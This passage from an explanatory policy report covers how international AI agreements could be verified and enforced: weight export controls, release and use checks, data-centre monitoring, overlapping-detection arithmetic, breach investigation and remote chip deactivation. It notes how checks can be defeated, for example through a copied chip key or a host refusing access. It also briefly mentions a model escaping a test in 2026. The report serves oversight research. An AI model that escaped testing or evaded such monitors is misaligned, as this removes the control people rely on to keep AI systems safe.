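Customs officers can't see model weights crossing a border, so the control would have relied heavily on companies applying for licences. An agreement with monitored data centres could do better, because taps on their external network connections can record the data that leaves.

The control applied to copies of a model, and foreigners could still use American AI services. American export law already made this distinction for software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. It has not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export, provided the user receives no code.

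The control on weights was never tested in practice. GAO, the American government's audit office, gives the rule's main compliance date as 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic and said it would hold back American innovation. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports the head of BIS as saying he wants to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

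BIS formally removed the control on model weights in its November 2026 rule. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says this largely confirmed the existing position. The stated reasons were about the rule as a whole, which mostly dealt with chips, so they are weak evidence on whether a control on weights alone could work.

### Does release come too late?

A model can do harm before anyone releases it. Its developer's staff may use it, a spy may steal it, or it may break out of a test, as happened in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. An agreement that applied only at release would not have covered the model during those seven months.

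Such an agreement would also give developers a reason not to release their best models. A company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a government could use one for espionage or weapons design. Neither would need to sell the model, so the threat of losing a market would not deter them.

Supporters of release rules can reply that many harms depend on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a model for a serious crime. A developer with 5,000 employees would probably have no such person on its staff. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and at the same rate about 800 of them would use it for a serious crime. Fraud, fake sexual images and help for amateur hackers mostly become possible at release.

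Regulators can also use release to obtain evidence about how a model was developed. China already examines training data as a condition of launching a service. An agreement could also require developers to hand over training records and incident reports in order to access members' markets. The evidence would arrive late, but developers planning to release a model would know from the start that they had to keep those records.

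The seriousness of the objection depends on which dangers the parties fear. Release rules help a good deal against crime and terrorism by people who could not build a model themselves, but very little against a developer losing control of its own model or a state secretly misusing one. An agreement aimed at those last two dangers would need its main checks before release.

### Checking how people use a model

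Rules on use apply closest to the harm, but they are usually the hardest to check. Inspectors might have to watch a few hundred large data centres to monitor computing facilities, but hundreds of millions of people to monitor use. Most requests are harmless and many are private. The same question about a software flaw might come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to repair it. When someone runs a published model on their own computer, there may be no log of what they do with it.

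Limits on autonomous weapons are also hard to check. A drone that needs a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update after inspectors leave. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is just as hard to check, because neither country is likely to let the other inspect its launch systems.

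Some narrow rules can be checked because a company runs the model for its users. Chatham House suggests controlling who can run queries, which ones, and at what scale. Providers already do some of this. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. If the hackers had been running a published model on their own machines instead of using Anthropic's service, the company would have had no records to examine or accounts to close.

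Outsiders can check whether an AI service follows a rule about its answers without seeing its logs. Suppose an agreement required every service to refuse requests for instructions to make nerve agents. Inspectors could open ordinary accounts and request the instructions. If a service failed to refuse 1% of such requests, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The accounts would have to look genuine, because a provider that recognised them could treat them differently.

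Companies that host other developers' open models could have the same duties. A model as large as R1 won't run on a normal laptop, so many people use it through a host, which can keep logs and block accounts. These duties would miss anyone who runs the model on their own server, and they will cover fewer people as smaller models become more capable.

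## Combining the points and responding to a breach

Every compliance point has a gap. A chip register can't show what the chips compute, customer checks miss a developer that owns its data centre, and release rules don't cover a model that the company never releases. Researchers who design agreements therefore combine several points, and the number they need depends mostly on what they want to forbid.

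### Three designs

The strictest draft, by Scher and colleagues, aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers know how to make such systems safe, which could take decades. One hidden project could defeat that aim, so the draft has controls at almost every point.

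The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to the agreement's technical body. The developer also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list.

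Factories that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips at a site are doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips, because advances in any of these would make the other checks less effective. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Monitoring research is probably the weakest part of the design, since a researcher can have an idea without using any chips.

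The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and would deny AI chips to those that don't.

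Harack and colleagues compare types of agreement instead of drafting one. They make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train across many small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. They still think states could verify rules on what data centres compute, given about five years of serious effort. In one scheme, purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres would send evidence to a separate computing centre that both sides had checked.

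Harack and colleagues do not think states could verify such rules today, but states could already verify an agreement to pool money or chips for a shared project, because a joint institution normally keeps its members informed. They are least hopeful about mobile devices, especially weapons, and expect verification to remain limited there even after five years. Weapons can't be kept permanently in a monitored building, and armies don't want rivals to examine their software.

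The finding on data centres is a forecast, and the trials so far have involved racks of servers, not whole sites. Harack and colleagues assume that training can be spread across data centres, so their scheme would also have to cover small ones, which others would first have to find.

In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the United States and China could check shared safety commitments. They group the methods into oversight (such as audits), proof (such as cryptographic proofs) and infrastructure (such as network taps). They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with input from governments and industry.

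| | What it obliges | Where others check | Who checks | Who must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues: halt** | No training above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22, chips in declared sites, limits on research | Chip factories, data centres, training runs, researchers | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | The United States and China, then nearly everyone |
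| **Harack and colleagues: data-centre rules** | Shared rules on developing and running AI | Devices in data centres and a jointly checked computing centre | The other parties, directly or through an institution | Every state with data centres that matter to the rules |
| **Harack and colleagues: weapon rules** | Limits on how AI-enabled weapons behave | The weapons themselves | Rival states, if armies let them | The states that have the weapons |
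| **Shih and colleagues: options for cooperation** | Nothing yet, since the parties would first choose their commitments | Depends on the commitment | Still to be agreed | The United States and China |

### Overlapping checks

Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. If three checks are independent:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

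Here each p is the share of breaches that one check catches. If each catches half, all three miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of breaches, so together they catch 87.5%.

The calculation fails if the checks all depend on one state's permission. Suppose inspectors count chips, read power sensors and re-run training work in a country that lets them in 60% of the time. Each check catches five out of six breaches when the inspectors get in, so it still catches half of all breaches overall. But together the three catch only about 60%, because they all fail when the state keeps the inspectors out.

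More checks that need the same permission could never raise the total above 60%, but a check that works from outside the country and catches half of all breaches would raise it to 80%. Satellites or foreign sales records might provide such a check for a large site. The parties could also treat a refusal of permission as a breach, but they still wouldn't know what had happened inside the site. In Iran, losing access left inspectors unable to trace material they had already verified.

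Relying on one supplier causes a similar problem. A location ping and a signed record of each job may both depend on the same secret key inside an Nvidia chip, so anyone who copied the key could defeat both checks. Checks that all start from the developer's own report are not independent either, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. By contrast, intelligence services can work without the host state's cooperation, and a whistleblower may manage to leave the country.

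More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, about 14% of honest sites will get at least one alarm. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.7%, but it also cuts detection from 87.5% to 50%. An agreement could use both rules, allowing questions after one alarm but requiring two for a formal accusation.

### From an anomaly to a finding

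Suppose a declared data centre has 29,000 H100s that are supposed to be answering customers' questions. An investigation might go like this:

1. Power sensors show a pattern typical of training. Analysts check for a faulty sensor and compare the readings with network records.
2. The joint body asks the host government for an explanation by a fixed date and tells the operator to keep its logs. Someone may have labelled a job wrongly, or a customer may have trained a small model without telling the operator.
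3. If the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, inspectors visit under managed access. They might re-run part of the work on a secure computer while the host covers unrelated equipment.
4. The inspectors report a breach, no breach, or too little evidence to decide. They also note whether the host government reported the problem itself, which may help to tell a dishonest company from a dishonest government.
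5. The other governments decide what to do.

The host country could block this process at the third step. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and decisions it takes on its own initiative require consensus. If that rule applies to these inspections, China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence services, which the draft supports.

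The parties also need to agree in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The IAEA has repeatedly reported that it could not rule out a diversion in Iran, which left governments to argue over how much doubt was acceptable. The draft avoids that argument by requiring owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify. This rule also gives a host a strong reason to cooperate, but an honest company could lose its service because someone else's sensor failed.

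### Acting before the breach pays off

A response can prevent a breach from succeeding only if:

time to notice + time to investigate + time to act < time until the breach pays off

In the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100 days. Suppose analysts take 14 days to notice it, the investigation takes 28 days and the response takes 7. The run would stop on day 49, about halfway through. With 100,000 chips, the developer would have finished on day 29. If the only clue were a chip register that owners update every 90 days, the response could come too late even for the slower run.

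Once training is complete, switching off the chips does not remove the model, because its owner can copy the weights onto a disk and hide them. This greatly increases the penalty needed to deter a breach. Let G be what the cheat gains from a finished model, L the penalty, and p the chance of detection. If detection always comes in time to stop the run, and an unfinished model is worth nothing, cheating does not pay when:

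p × L > (1 − p) × G

If detection comes only afterwards, the cheat keeps the gain either way, so the condition becomes:

p × L > G

With an 87.5% chance of detection and a gain of 100, the penalty must exceed about 14 in the first case and 114 in the second, so late detection requires a penalty eight times as large. A half-trained model may still be useful, which would narrow the difference. Few penalties on a major power could match the gain if its government believed the model would give it a lasting military advantage.

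Speed matters even more for a low threshold, because the 29,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in a single day, too fast for any investigation. The parties would have to make such a run difficult in advance, for example by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, so that a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would also end the safe uses of existing AI, and they thought strong verification would be enough.

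### What the other parties can do

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed the choice of a proportionate response as a question for future research. The main options differ in who controls them and how soon they would affect a training run:

| Response | Who controls it | How fast it works | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping chip sales or maintenance** | Governments with power over chipmakers and equipment suppliers | Days to order, months or years to weaken a state that already has chips | A supplier country holds back a competitor |
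| **Trade measures** | Importing countries | Usually months | A government protects its own companies |
| **Domestic penalties** | The host government and its courts | Hours for a shutdown, often years for a fine | A government punishes a rival company and spares a favoured one |
| **Suspending reciprocal duties** | The other parties | Immediately, if the agreement allows it | A state uses a minor breach as an excuse to leave |
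| **Disabling chips remotely** | Whoever holds the keys | Minutes, if the chips are connected and the mechanism works | A rival or hacker shuts down hospitals, banks or military systems |

A ban on chip sales would do little about a training run already under way. It would hurt a country that imports all its chips more than China, which makes its own and has held up American chips at its border. Refusing to service chipmaking machines could reduce production, but that would also take time. Both measures would be more credible if a joint body had first found a breach, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China for its own reasons.

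Trade measures like those of the Montreal Protocol could also reach companies that don't need foreign chips, though not military laboratories.

The host government can act fastest, since it can cut off a data centre's electricity the same day. If a company has deceived its government, cutting the power may be enough. But if the government ordered the run, the other parties need a response of their own.

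The other parties could respond to a breach by suspending some of their own duties. A state that answers a hidden training run by abandoning its own training limit brings back the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. If it also expels foreign inspectors, it will probably lose its own inspectors abroad, just when it most needs to know what the other side is doing. Suspending a benefit, such as easier access to chips, would be a safer first step because inspections could continue.

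#### Who holds the switch

The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if compliance "cannot be verified". If disabling chips required approval from both the United States and China, neither could misuse the mechanism alone, but each could also block its use against its own chips. The mechanism would then work against other countries but not against the two that matter most.

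The designers could reverse this by making chips stop unless both countries regularly renewed a licence. Neither country could then protect a forbidden run, but each could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. Letting a neutral body renew licences during a dispute, or making chips slow down for a few weeks before they stop, could reduce that danger, but either safeguard would also give a country that cheats more time.

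For now the question is partly theoretical. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing controls that could withstand tampering by a competent state would take two to five years, even if that state faced serious consequences for it. They think adding these controls to existing chips could then take another one to two years.

Smaller countries have proposed a different kind of switch. At a summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should be able to turn off AI it had bought, and wanted this to be a condition of purchase. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* quotes her remarks. Such a switch would protect the buyer from a dangerous service but would not stop the developer from training the next model.

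#### Sanctions and force

If export controls and inspections fail, Scher and colleagues propose responding first with diplomacy and sanctions, which could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. They cite earlier cases where countries intervened to stop breaches of arms control agreements. They also say that governments could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage.

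The danger that attacking a data centre would lead to war would depend on who owned it. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. It would probably also end inspections everywhere else in that country, as the attacks on Iran did. Force could still deter a small state, but relying on it would make the agreement far stricter for weak countries than for the two countries in charge of it.

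### Where governments stand

No government has accepted anything close to the MIRI draft, but more have begun to call for controls. Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate French initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Emmanuel Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement to its principles, which would give the Paris Call a means of enforcement.

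The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further at the end of the summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking states to develop within the next year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung says the framework would include independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents.

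The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and was neither a treaty nor regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

The United States and China are holding their own talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces their dialogue to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China made a formal announcement after the summit, but the United States at first did not. In September both announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* says the next round was due in November. The subjects the US treasury secretary described that month were warnings about incidents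 and methods for testing models, and did not include inspections.

Even this limited exchange would require information that neither government reliably gets from its own companies. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

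China has broader powers over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Delo reports that China has sent officials into its AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. A government that does this could probably enforce some treaty duties at home, but foreign observers would still have to trust its account.

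### Would the leading powers accept inspection?

Sceptics can point to what the United States and China have said and done. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation at an AI summit in India, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) notes that the United States still signed the summit's statement, which contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. In an article cited by Berliner Zeitung, Gill and Renata Dwan recall that neither the United States nor China backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for the lead.

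Each government would also suspect the other's inspectors of spying. *Local detours on a narrow path* adds a problem specific to China, where regulators can lack the independence or power to apply national law consistently, let alone an international treaty.

One reply, set out in Lawfare, is that confidential checks would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without exposing their secrets. Dong makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published in China by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

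This is a good answer to a government that would accept limits but fears espionage, though not to Kratsios, who objected to global governance itself. The technology also doesn't settle which sites belong on the list, and a military may refuse to list any of its own.

*Local detours on a narrow path* cites China's civilian nuclear industry as a counterexample to the sceptics. International inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies, even though those agencies are not independent of the Communist Party. The precedent is limited because China is one of the five states the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and it chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. A similar AI agreement might open large commercial data centres to inspectors, but not military ones.

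Governments also change their minds. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades before it accepted them in the 1987 missile treaty. Within months of Kratsios's speech, the administration he represented had begun talks with China about AI risks. Pressure is also coming from inside the industry. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Opening a data centre to a rival would still be a much bigger step than holding talks or signing a petition.

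Some researchers therefore recommend smaller steps. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to prepare verification measures before they need them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their full agreement does not exist, and they would also start with transparency and confidence-building.

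These steps would not limit anyone's training runs, but delaying them would delay verification. Harack and colleagues allow five years for verifying data-centre rules, assuming serious work throughout. If the two governments start that work only after a disaster has persuaded them to sign an agreement, neither will yet be able to check the other's compliance.
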